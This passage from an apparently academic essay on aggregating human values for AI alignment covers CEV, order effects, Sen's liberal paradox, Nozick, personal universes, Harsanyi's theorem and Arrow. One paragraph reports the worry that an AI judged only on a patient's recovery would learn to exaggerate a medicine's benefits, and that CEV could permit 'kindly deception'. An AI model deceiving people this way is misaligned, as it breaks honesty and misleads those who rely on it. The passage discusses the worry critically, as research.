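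Requiring that she know everything would not let us choose the procedure without consulting her. Knowing everything would take a mind vastly larger than hers. Carlsmith imagines his own fully informed self as a creature with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Even that creature would have to decide how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to particular intuitions, and knowing all the facts would not settle this.

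A person's present attitudes could determine which procedure she uses to reflect. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value, and some people would choose procedures that permanently protect their errors from correction. Letting her ideal self choose is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that is. Requiring only that the resulting self approve of the procedure excludes very little, since successful brainwashing would also meet that requirement. Carlsmith concludes that choosing an idealisation involves a value judgement, and that people should treat their possible selves as advisers whom they may ignore.

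Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He wrote that you can't define wisdom by asking which definition you would choose if you were wiser, but you can ask which you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the process from there. Extrapolation has to start from a person's current self. This avoids the circularity by choosing a starting point and a direction, but Carlsmith says no fact about the world can make that choice for us.

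A possible reply is that people could change in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. An exhausted woman can trust the judgment she will have after a night's sleep, and once rested, she can decide whether to spend a month studying. This seems right for the early steps, but a long series of changes that each seemed reasonable at the time could still lead somewhere she would have rejected at the start.

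### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose a woman gives away £10 a week, half to her brother, who is short of money, and half to strangers abroad, who are much poorer. She is about to hear two arguments.

The argument from distance is that suffering matters equally wherever it happens. It persuades her to give strangers £8 if she already gives them at least £4. If she gives them less, she dismisses it as an attack on family life. The argument from loyalty is that someone who treats her brother as one claimant among millions is a poor sister. It persuades her to cut the strangers' share to £2 if she gives them £6 or less. If she gives them more, she dismisses it as an excuse for favouritism.

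| Order | Strangers' share at the start | After one argument | After both | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, then loyalty | £5 | £8 | £8 | £8 |
| Loyalty, then distance | £5 | £2 | £2 | £2 |

The arguments and facts are the same in both cases, and she is equally consistent at either endpoint. At £8 she can say that hearing about loyalty first would have prejudiced her, and at £2 she can say the same about distance. If there is nothing further to learn, more information can't help her choose between them.

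Simply making her more open-minded doesn't help. If she found each argument persuasive whatever her current view, she would switch between £8 and £2 every time she heard them, and never settle. She could instead judge both arguments from her starting point. One would raise the strangers' share by £3 and the other would lower it by £3, leaving it at £5. That gives a definite answer, but only by giving special authority to the view she held before she heard either argument.

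If both orders are equally likely, Yudkowsky would call this spread, and the machine should leave the decision to her. But if her teacher always begins with loyalty, her extrapolated wish is perfectly predictable and has no spread, even though the teacher's choice of order determined her values.

The order of the steps in the extrapolation can matter in the same way. The girl with anorexia wishes that she never felt hungry. If the machine first tells her what starvation does to the body, she may give up the wish. If it first makes her more like the person she wishes she were, she may keep the wish even after learning the same facts. Yudkowsky would let programmers try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement. He also acknowledged that different starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and was content with that so long as each was a good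 place to live. That is reasonable when the endpoints are £8 and £2. Most plausible versions of the woman would also reject some of the same things, such as burning the money. But his position requires a standard for what counts as a good place to live, and her two later selves may not share one.

### Does deliberation bring people together?

Researchers have studied how people's views change when they learn a little more and talk for a while, although nobody has observed people who know everything. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to mediate discussions of social and political questions. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted a statement of common ground, then revised it in response to their criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved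 towards a shared position.

James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) studied a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses them in moderated groups and puts questions to experts. More than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend on five issues, including immigration and health care. Compared with a control group, they became much less polarised by party on policy and came to dislike the other party less.

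Discussion can drive groups further apart when like-minded people talk only to one another. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) brought together about 60 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group was drawn either from liberal Boulder or from conservative Colorado Springs. Opinions within the groups became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. So if a machine extrapolates what people would value if they had "grown up farther together", the result depends heavily on which people grow up together.

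People may also come to agree on policy when their factual mistakes are corrected, even if their values stay the same. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that offered contrary evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This supports the part of CEV about knowing more, but it doesn't show whether people who agreed on every fact would want the same things.

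There is less evidence about moral argument. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. In the campus food receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent for the meat group and stayed at 52 for the charity group. Argument can evidently change what people value, at least for a while, but the two groups diverged because they had studied different things.

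Order effects resemble the case of the woman with £10 more closely. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which one can kill one person to save several. The order of the versions influenced philosophers' judgements at least as much as other people's. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions, or when participants had to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) found that considering a single counterexample made people less confident in the principle that one should always do the most good, and that the change lasted several hours.

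None of these experiments shows that long reflection would leave people with permanently different values. People might reach different conclusions over a lifetime than over several hours, and a philosopher who learned of the order effect might correct for it. But because the effect appears even in professional philosophers, who are practised at careful thought, it is hard to assume that intelligence and care alone would stop the order in which people consider questions from influencing their values. The deliberative polls do show convergence, but their organisers provided balanced briefings and trained moderators.

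### Rejecting the search for an endpoint

Several papers from 2026 express doubt that there is a single set of values to find. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique, static target. CEV doesn't need a static target, because it allows people's wishes to change the procedure. It would be a bigger problem for CEV if small changes to the procedure produced very different wishes.

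*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to coherence itself. Evolution gave people many drives that respond to different challenges, and the apparent inconsistency between them helps people cope with situations that no intelligence could have predicted. The drives also keep one another from going to extremes. Avoiding extremes doesn't require inconsistency, though, since the man who split his £100 between spending and giving did so while maximising one function. The point about unforeseen situations is stronger, because a machine that extrapolates a coherent set of values may discard a drive whose use nobody has discovered yet.

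Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, like Yudkowsky, distrust people's present preferences. They cite surveys in which 54 per cent of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, and 68 per cent of Europeans thought that bribery or connections were often the easiest way to get some services. An AI trained to fit in with such practices would help to preserve them, although the same people say they want a fair society. But they object that CEV still makes what people would want the final test, so an AI following it would deceive people if their idealised selves approved of kindly deception.

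They propose a minimum standard for AI. An AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but never by being inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. Within those limits it can adapt to different values, for example by giving different career advice to people who put their families first. Suppose a patient would take her medicine more reliably if she overestimated its benefits. An AI judged only by her recovery would learn to exaggerate them. Under the proposed standard, it may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but it may not lie.

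Part of this floor is already in CEV, since nobody can work out what people would want if they knew more without accurate information and competent reasoning. The disagreement is about whether honesty and lawfulness should bind the machine even when idealised people would waive them. Kazeev and Phan argue that these standards help in achieving almost any set of goals, and that people can check them against something other than opinion. For instance, an auditor could compare an AI's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. They concede that putting such standards first is a choice rooted in a tradition, so Carlsmith's point applies to them as well. Their floor needs much less prediction than CEV, but it leaves more undecided. For example, the woman could give either £8 or £2 to strangers without anyone lying or breaking the law.

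In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but do not assume that extrapolating ideas of flourishing would lead to one coherent endpoint. They envisage several stable ways of living well, suited to different people and circumstances, and want users and communities to choose which one a system supports. A person might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, which they distinguish from imposing those goals on her. This leaves the woman in charge of her own reflection. But if she asks the assistant to help her think about her giving, it still has to present one of the arguments first.

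## Can one world be the best possible for everyone?

The woman who gives away £10 a week might settle on giving strangers either £8 or £2 of it, however long she thinks about it, and other people may end up further apart than that. People with different values could still have the same favourite world if it gave each of them what they wanted. The first LessWrong commenter's utopia would have to be such a world.

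Call such a world an individually maximal utopia, meaning that every person's utility in it is as high as it is in any possible world. To find out whether there is one, we can collect for each person i the set of worlds that come first in that person's own ranking:

Bᵢ = {w : uᵢ(w) ≥ uᵢ(v) for every possible world v}.

An individually maximal utopia exists if and only if at least one world belongs to all of these sets.

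Suppose Ann likes a quiet town and Ben likes a lively one. They could share either kind of town or live in separate towns. The last column shows Ann's utilities if she also minds anyone living noisily, even out of earshot, and this lowers her utility by 4.

| World | Ben | Ann | Ann, if she minds noise anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet town | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Lively town | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Two separate towns | 10 | 10 | 6 |

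If Ann cares only about her own surroundings, the quiet town and the separate towns are equally good for her, and no world is better. Ben's best worlds are the lively town and the separate towns. The separate towns are therefore best for both of them, which makes them an individually maximal utopia. If Ann minds noise anywhere, the separate towns give her only 6, and her one best world is the quiet town. The quiet town gives Ben 2, so no world is best for both of them.

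Such a utopia is also impossible if even one person has no best world. If a man would always like another year of healthy life, for any world in which he lives n years there is a better one in which he lives n + 1. This can happen even if his utility has an upper limit. With u = 1 − 1/n, a thousand years gives him 0.999, but no finite lifespan gives him 1. The first commenter's proviso about whether a maximum exists allows for such cases. We could require only a world within 0.001 of each person's limit, but this doesn't work if someone's utility has no limit.

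When people can't rank some options against each other, more worlds can count as acceptable to everyone, provided we require only that nobody prefers a different world, rather than that everyone ranks the same world best. If someone can't rank an orchestra job against a hospital job, and prefers no other job to either, she has no best job, but a world where she has either one could meet the looser requirement.

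### Weaker kinds of utopia

A world is Pareto-optimal if we can't make it better for one person without making it worse for another. Suppose Ann and Ben now share a moderately noisy town, which gives them a utility of 5 each, and Ann dislikes noise even in places where she doesn't live. Moving to separate towns would give Ann 6 and Ben 10, so both would be better off than they are now. This arrangement is also Pareto-optimal, because the only option better for Ann is sharing a quiet town, which is worse for Ben. Sharing a quiet town is Pareto-optimal too, even though it would leave Ben worse off than he is now.

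If an individually maximal utopia exists, every Pareto-optimal world is one, because in any other world someone could do better by moving to the utopia and nobody would do worse. So if Ann and Ben rank two Pareto-optimal worlds in opposite orders, no world is best for both.

The first commenter's case for cooperating doesn't depend on there being one world that is best for everyone. Ann and Ben both have a reason to cooperate in building a second town, since each prefers it to what they have now. But an improvement for everyone can leave people far from what they most want, and when several such improvements are available, people may disagree about which to choose.

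### What prevents a common best world?

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) sketches a society in which each person has a private world, Wᵢ, that only they can alter. The whole world is a combination of these private worlds. If every combination is possible, and each person cares only about their own part and has a favourite version of it, combining the favourites gives an individually maximal utopia. Bathroom walls are roughly like this, since one man can paint his blue regardless of the colour his neighbour chooses.

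Scarcity rules out some of the combinations. Two families can't both have the only house on a lake to themselves. How serious this is depends on which worlds we count as possible. If we allow worlds with more lakes, each family can have a lake to itself. But if two sisters each want their grandmother's ring, and not a copy, they can't both have it in any world.

Even unlimited resources can't give everyone the goods that depend on rank. If two chess players each want above all to be the strongest in the world, at least one of them will be disappointed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) expects the members of a lasting ideal community to have different talents and enjoy one another's, instead of "competing for primacy along the same dimensions". That would suit a player who could be just as happy as the best cellist, but not one who cares only about chess.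 Splitting the players into separate villages would let each of them be a local champion, but they may want to beat everyone.

Ann's dislike of noise she can't hear is a nosy preference, meaning a preference about how other people live that doesn't depend on how it affects one's own life. Nosy preferences needn't be hostile. A mother may want her daughter to be safe for the daughter's own sake. If the daughter loves racing motorcycles, she keeps racing in her own best world but gives it up in her mother's. But if the mother wants her daughter to have whatever life the daughter likes best, they can share a best world. Nosy preferences rule out a common best world only when they conflict with what the other people want for themselves.

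### Sen's liberal paradox

Nosy preferences also cause trouble for standards much weaker than individual maximality. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that society should let you sleep on your back or your belly as you please, even if most people are "nosey enough" to have a view about it. He then asked whether a rule for ranking social outcomes could respect even a little of this freedom. The rule has to produce a ranking without cycles and meet three conditions:

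- Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have some pair of outcomes that the rule ranks as they do, whatever anyone else prefers.

Sen proved that no rule can do all of this. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long banned as obscene. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings:

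| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book is his own affair, and he would rather nobody did. So "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's own affair, and he would rather read it than leave it unread. So "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
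3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". So by the Pareto principle, "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The three rankings form a cycle, so each outcome is ranked below another. If a planner lets each man choose for himself, Lewd reads the book, although both men would prefer that Prude read it. If the planner gives the book to Prude instead, Prude has to read a book he would rather leave alone.

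The two men have different favourite outcomes, so there is no individually maximal utopia here. If there were one, nobody would prefer any other outcome to it, so neither a private right nor a unanimous preference could put another outcome above it. Sen's paradox therefore could not affect the choice of the best outcome.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* points out that the two men's choices aren't independent, since at most one of them can read the book. But the same difficulty arises with fully independent choices in an example that Allan Gibbard published in 1974. Alice loves blue and hates red, her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow, and they hate each other. Suppose that for each of them, having their own house in the colour they love is worth 1, and seeing the other stuck with a colour the other hates is worth 2.

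| Alice's house | Bob's house | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yellow | 3 | 0 |
| Red | Yellow | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | Green | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Green | 0 | 3 |

Left to themselves, they paint the houses blue and green and get 1 each. Both would prefer red and yellow.

Now suppose that spite is worth only 0.1 to each of them. Blue and green still give them 1 each, while red and yellow give them 0.1 each, so free choice no longer conflicts with the Pareto principle. But Alice still most prefers the outcome in which Bob's house is yellow, which gives her 1.1, and Bob still most prefers the one in which hers is red. So in this example Sen's conflict requires strong nosy preferences, but any spite, however weak, rules out an individually maximal utopia.

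### Replies to Sen

Many commentators reply that Sen's condition misdescribes rights, because a right over one's own affairs should include the right to bargain it away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to what happens without a deal. Gibbard proposed a weaker version of liberalism that allows such contracts and is compatible with the Pareto principle whatever people prefer. But the contract may be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody would have to check what he reads in private. Even if Prude keeps his word, he gets only his second choice.

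Marc Masat suggested in 2014 that Prude and Lewd could do without a contract by choosing in turn. If Prude goes first, he knows that Lewd will read the book if he leaves it, so he reads it himself. This works because there is only one copy. It would not help Alice and Bob, because each is better off choosing the colour they love, whatever the other has chosen.

Another reply is to limit the Pareto principle, which Sen himself thought liberals might have to do. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) distinguishes between people's preferences and their interests, which helps to identify the preferences that cause the conflict. It calls someone nonpaternalistic if his preferences are consistent with his own interest and other people's preferences. Prude and Lewd both fail this test. For example, Lewd prefers "Prude reads" to "no one reads", against Prude's will, even though Lewd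 himself doesn't read the book in either case. If each man instead cared about his own reading and otherwise went along with the other's wishes, both would rank "Lewd reads" first, "no one reads" second and "Prude reads" last. The paradox would disappear, and they would have an individually maximal utopia.

Mapping Ignorance, a website about research, describes a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people understand the same events differently. Prude, for instance, may see Lewd's reading as corruption, while Lewd sees it as education.

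### Nozick's many communities

Nozick thinks it incredible that one kind of society could be best for everyone, and proposes letting people sort themselves into many societies. He asks us to imagine a world we would like to live in, whose inhabitants can also imagine worlds and move to them. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they think would last. You could not make yourself the absolute monarch of a stable world, for example, because your subjects would leave for a world without you.

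There may be no stable worlds. Nozick gives the example of communities in which n people produce n² units of utility and share them equally. Ten people get 10 units each and eleven get 11, so everyone keeps leaving for a larger community. Like the man who always wants another year of life, they always have a better option.

In real life, the closest equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a society of many communities that people can join, shape and leave, and in which nobody can force their vision on others. It is only a rough equivalent, because people can't create the neighbours they would like, moving is expensive, and communities affect one another.

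The framework gives Ann and Ben a town each, which is enough if Ann cares only about her own surroundings. If she minds noise anywhere, the framework leaves her utility at 6. Nozick argues that people who are unhappy just because they know nonconformists exist have not been harmed by them and have had no rights violated. That may be a good reason to leave Ben alone, but it doesn't raise Ann's utility.

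In *The framework for utopia*, Bader accepts that no world is best for everyone. He argues that we can hope to fully satisfy only people's "self-regarding first-order preferences". By "first-order" he means preferences about one's own community rather than about the framework that contains it. Preferences about how other communities live will often conflict. Nozick's imperialists, who would force everyone into one kind of community, may live in the community they like best and still want the freedom to conquer the rest. Missionaries, who want others to join them willingly, can accept the framework but aren't fully satisfied until other people's preferences change.

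Even preferences about one's own community can conflict when they involve particular people. Bader describes a community that could not survive without one member, who would rather live somewhere else. In Nozick's imagined worlds, the other members could imagine a replacement. A real village with one doctor may not find another, and a man who wants to live with the woman he loves doesn't want a replacement. Whether the villagers' gain could justify making the doctor stay depends on how one weighs it against the doctor's loss.

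The framework also doesn't easily accommodate people who have preferences about their future preferences. Suppose a novice wants to join a monastery that will hold him to his vows even if he later wants to leave. Nozick would let people make binding contracts with their communities. But Bader notes that enforcing such a contract conflicts with the argument for the framework, because a community stops being a utopia for anyone who would rather be elsewhere. The monastery may trap the older monk if it can enforce the vows, but if it can't, the novice doesn't get the binding commitment he wanted.

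### A universe for each person

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, takes separation much further. He assumes that someone has found a way to learn each person's values, and proposes to avoid combining them by giving each person a simulated universe, which a superintelligent machine would keep adjusting to that person's extrapolated wishes. The other inhabitants could be characters without inner lives. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for people to forget they were in a simulation, so that they didn't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds was real.

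This is close to the favourable case in which everyone has a world of their own. A house on a lake requires only computing power, and every chess player can be world champion. Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to have less suitable worlds. But this exception is too narrow, because people who wish each other well can also lose by separating.

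Suppose Carla and Dev are a couple. Each of them values having everything arranged to their own taste at 10, and an arrangement halfway between their tastes at 7. Living with their real partner adds 5.

| World | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Separate universes with simulated partners | 10 | 10 |
| A shared universe with compromises | 12 | 12 |
| A shared universe arranged to Carla's taste | 15 | 5 |
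| A shared universe arranged to Dev's taste | 5 | 15 |

Their separate universes aren't even Pareto-optimal, since both would do better by sharing one and compromising. Yampolskiy would let them share, with the option of a "divorce", and acknowledges that a shared universe would fit each of them less closely. But the compromise isn't best for either of them, and they can't both have the universe they like most. Once people care about real companions, separate universes can't guarantee each person the best possible world for them.

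A conscious partner, made by the machine to share all Carla's tastes, might satisfy her if she wants a real companion and doesn't mind who it is, but not if she wants Dev himself. The new partner would also be another person, with a best world of his own. If the machine designed him to want exactly what Carla wants, it would break a rule of Nozick's own model. Nozick doesn't let people imagine companions who by definition want to live in the imagined world, because people could then fill their worlds with willing slaves.

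Wanting to know the truth causes a similar problem. An astronomer may want to discover how the universe began. She lives in a simulated universe, has forgotten that it is simulated, and discovers a beginning that never happened. Her preference was about the real universe, so the false discovery doesn't satisfy it, although she may be just as happy because she will never find out. She could consistently assign a utility of 10 to a true discovery and 3 to a convincing false one. If she wants humanity to investigate one reality together, telling her that she is in a simulation won't satisfy her either, as long as everyone else is in a different universe.

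Separation also affects people's wishes about their own values. A woman may want people who really disagree with her to challenge her opinions, so that she can find out which are worth keeping. A universe that adapts to her might supply opponents, but they would be selected to suit her. Yampolskiy suggests that people could visit one another's universes and pick up new values there. This would help, but the more time she spends on such visits, the more her life depends on what other people want. He also acknowledges that some people might try to sabotage others' universes, and that we would need to study how living in a "fake" world affects people.

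### Agreement at a higher level

Some writers on LessWrong hope that people who disagree about particulars will agree once we describe their values abstractly enough. For example, Ann wants quiet and Ben wants noise, but both want to live somewhere that suits them. One argument is that abstract descriptions have fewer parts, so different concrete wishes can fit the same description. At the most abstract level, perhaps everyone wants human beings to flourish.

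Sometimes the abstract description shows that the conflict was about means. If Ann wants quiet only so she can sleep, and Ben likes loud parties because he enjoys company, thick walls may satisfy them both. We can test whether sleep is all Ann wants by asking if she would be content in a soundproofed house next to his.

In other cases, people agree only because the description leaves out what they disagree about. Suppose Ann and Ben can have a quiet town, a lively town, a middling town or a flooded town. If we group the first three as "dry towns", both prefer a dry town to a flooded one, even if the dry town is picked at random. But they have to live in a particular town, and they still disagree about which one. If we divide worlds simply into "good" and "bad", we can get everyone to agree, but that agreement is uninformative, like the utility function that fits any behaviour, and doesn't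 help us decide what to build.

Abstract agreement therefore supports a more modest hope, that some worlds would make nearly everyone happy enough. Suppose someone hates seafood so much that its mere existence annoys him. His best world has no seafood, so it can't also be a seafood lover's best world, but he could still have a very good life in a world where everyone eats what they like. If people are satisficers, as the third LessWrong commenter thought, such a world might be enough for them. Reflection might also remove some nosy preferences, though perhaps not all of them.

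### Changing people to fit the world

If no world is best for everyone, one could change the people. A drug that stopped Ann from minding other people's noise would raise her score for separate towns from 6 to 10, and one world would again be best for everyone. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the definition refers to her utility function before or after the drug.

If we judge each world by the preferences people have in that world, we could make any world an individually maximal utopia by making everyone indifferent to everything, since someone who ranks all worlds equally is always in one of the worlds she ranks highest. Bader finds a similar problem in Nozick's definition of a stable community. It requires only that the members want to stay, so brainwashing or killing the discontented would satisfy it.

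It seems better to judge each world by the preferences people have now, and to count any change in those preferences as one of the facts about that world. Ann's rating then depends on what she thinks of the drug. If she thinks her annoyance at distant parties is petty and wishes she could be rid of it, she can give 10 to the world where she and Ben live in separate towns and she no longer minds the parties, which makes that world best for both of them. If she thinks instead that noisy lives are degrading and that the drug would only blind her to this, she might give the same world a 3, for the same kind of reason that the violinist refused to become a contented filing clerk.

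Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people developing values that respect one another's choices. If people develop such values through experience and argument, in ways they would endorse beforehand, one world could become the best for everyone without anyone being overridden. Nozick also expects a utopia's inhabitants to differ somewhat from people today, but he writes that "People are not to be transformed" and wants only a "short nice history" to separate the two.

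Children are a harder case, because they don't yet have settled preferences that their upbringing could override. Teaching Ann's daughter to tolerate noise would not go against any view she already holds, although it might go against Ann's. But the same is true of teaching her to love whatever town is cheapest for the authorities to build. Either upbringing could lead her to consider her world the best possible, so we need some standard besides how well her preferences fit the world to choose between them.

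## How can values be combined when no world is best for everyone?

If Ann minds noise she can't hear, no single world is best for both her and Ben, and a planner choosing for both must weigh her loss against his gain. Classical utilitarians would add up the happiness in each world and pick the world with the largest total. But as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham and Mill gave almost no reason for adding up happiness rather than giving extra weight to whoever was worse off.

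### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi supplied a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The planner's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if someone also finds it better, the planner ranks it higher. This is the Pareto principle, applied to gambles.

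It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where every weight aᵢ is above zero, and ranks gambles by their average W.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people. Say that Ann would like an apple, Ben would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. The planner can toss a coin in two ways:

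| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Ben | Coconuts for both |
| Second toss | Apple for Ann, coconut for Ben | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Ben |

Either toss gives Ann an even chance of an apple and Ben an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the planner doesn't either. If two coconuts have a value of 0, it follows that

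W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

Only Ann's fruit can vary in the first term on the right, so the planner has to follow her preferences there. That term therefore equals her utility multiplied by some weight. By the same reasoning, the second term equals Ben's utility multiplied by some weight.

A planner who cares about equality can object to the comparison of the two tosses. The second always leaves one person with a coconut and the other with something better, while the first leaves them equal however the coin lands. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that this inequality makes neither Ann's nor Ben's prospects worse.

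The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that it fails when they don't. Two opposing generals may both welcome a battle because each is sure of winning. At least one is mistaken, so their agreement is a poor reason for a planner to want the battle. Small violations of the Pareto principle matter less, because they leave the planner's ranking close to a weighted sum, as *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves.

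### Whose units?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) observes that no theorem of this kind could guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of people's utility numbers already meant something. But each person's unit is arbitrary, as in the example of the two travellers and their holidays.

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between three plans for a town they share.

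| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ann, from 0 to 1 | Ben, from 0 to 1 | Rescaled sum | Product of the original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 18 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

X has the highest sum with the original numbers. If we double Ben's numbers, which represents his preferences equally well, the sums for X, Y and Z become 10, 12 and 8, and Y wins. If we instead multiply his original numbers by ten, the sums are 10, 36 and 40, and Z wins. Y comes first whenever the multiplier is between 4/3 and 6. Anyone who adds the original numbers is therefore assuming that one of Ann's units matters as much as one of Ben's.

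People make comparisons like this all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He thought such judgements could be true or false. On his account, people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same circumstances because their genes, upbringing and experience differ, but the psychological laws that connect these factors to satisfaction are the same for everyone. We know little about those laws, so we often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He admitted that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

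Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected instead that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being, because they come from choices between gambles. Ann's 6 for plan Y means she would accept Y in place of a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Z. She might accept Y because it is nearly as good for her as X, or because she hates taking risks. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" weren't precise enough to pick out one scale, so Harsanyi was free to make them precise by using choices between gambles. But she accepts that his theorem supports only a weighted sum.

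According to the philosopher John Broome, we set the common scale partly by making ethical judgements about whose benefit counts for more. Nebel, who quotes this view, disagrees and thinks there is probably some independent way of comparing people. If Broome is right, a planner can't use the sum to find out whether to favour Ann, because working out the sum requires first deciding how much Ann's benefits count.

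### Rescaling and bargaining

Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes Y win. This method assumes that moving from the worst option to the best matters equally for everyone, even if Ann's health depends on the plan and Ben cares only about the colour of the benches. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this method and alternatives, such as the average-to-best scale Armstrong uses for one person's preferences.

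As on Armstrong's scale, the result depends on which options we include. Suppose we add a plan W that is worth 0 to Ann and −12 to Ben. Nobody would choose it, but it widens Ben's range from 4 to 16, so X, Y and Z now score 0.75, 0.94 and 1 for him. Adding Ann's scores gives totals of 1.75, 1.54 and 1, so X wins. Ben could make Y win again by pretending that W is no worse for him than X. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that people can sometimes gain by lying under any rescaling method that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome, unless the method makes one person a dictator.

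Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalise the variance of people's utilities because they think this comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. If we count the plans equally, this method chooses Y from the first three plans, but it also switches to X when we add W. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explores weights that explicitly depend on the menu, and it makes use of options like X, which are best for one person and worst for everyone else.

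John Nash's bargaining solution doesn't need a common unit for people's utilities. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, where each person's gain is their utility minus what they would get without an agreement. If both people would get 0 without one, the products are 0, 18 and 0, so the solution picks Y. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten changes the products to 0, 180 and 0, and it still picks Y. Adding W makes no difference, because Ben would prefer no agreement to W.

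Nash's method takes the no-agreement point as given. Suppose Ann can credibly threaten to leave Ben at −6 if they don't agree, without making herself worse off. Ben's gains are now 6 from X and 9 from Y, so the products are 10 × 6 = 60 for X and 6 × 9 = 54 for Y. Ann gets her favourite plan because she can hurt Ben. This may be a good prediction of how people bargain, but it is a poor reason to think X is the fair choice.

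### Why rankings aren't enough

If a planner knows only how people rank the options, combining their values is even harder. Suppose three people rank the plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while meeting these conditions:

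- The Pareto principle, which Sen's paradox also used.
- Independence: how society ranks X against Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail.

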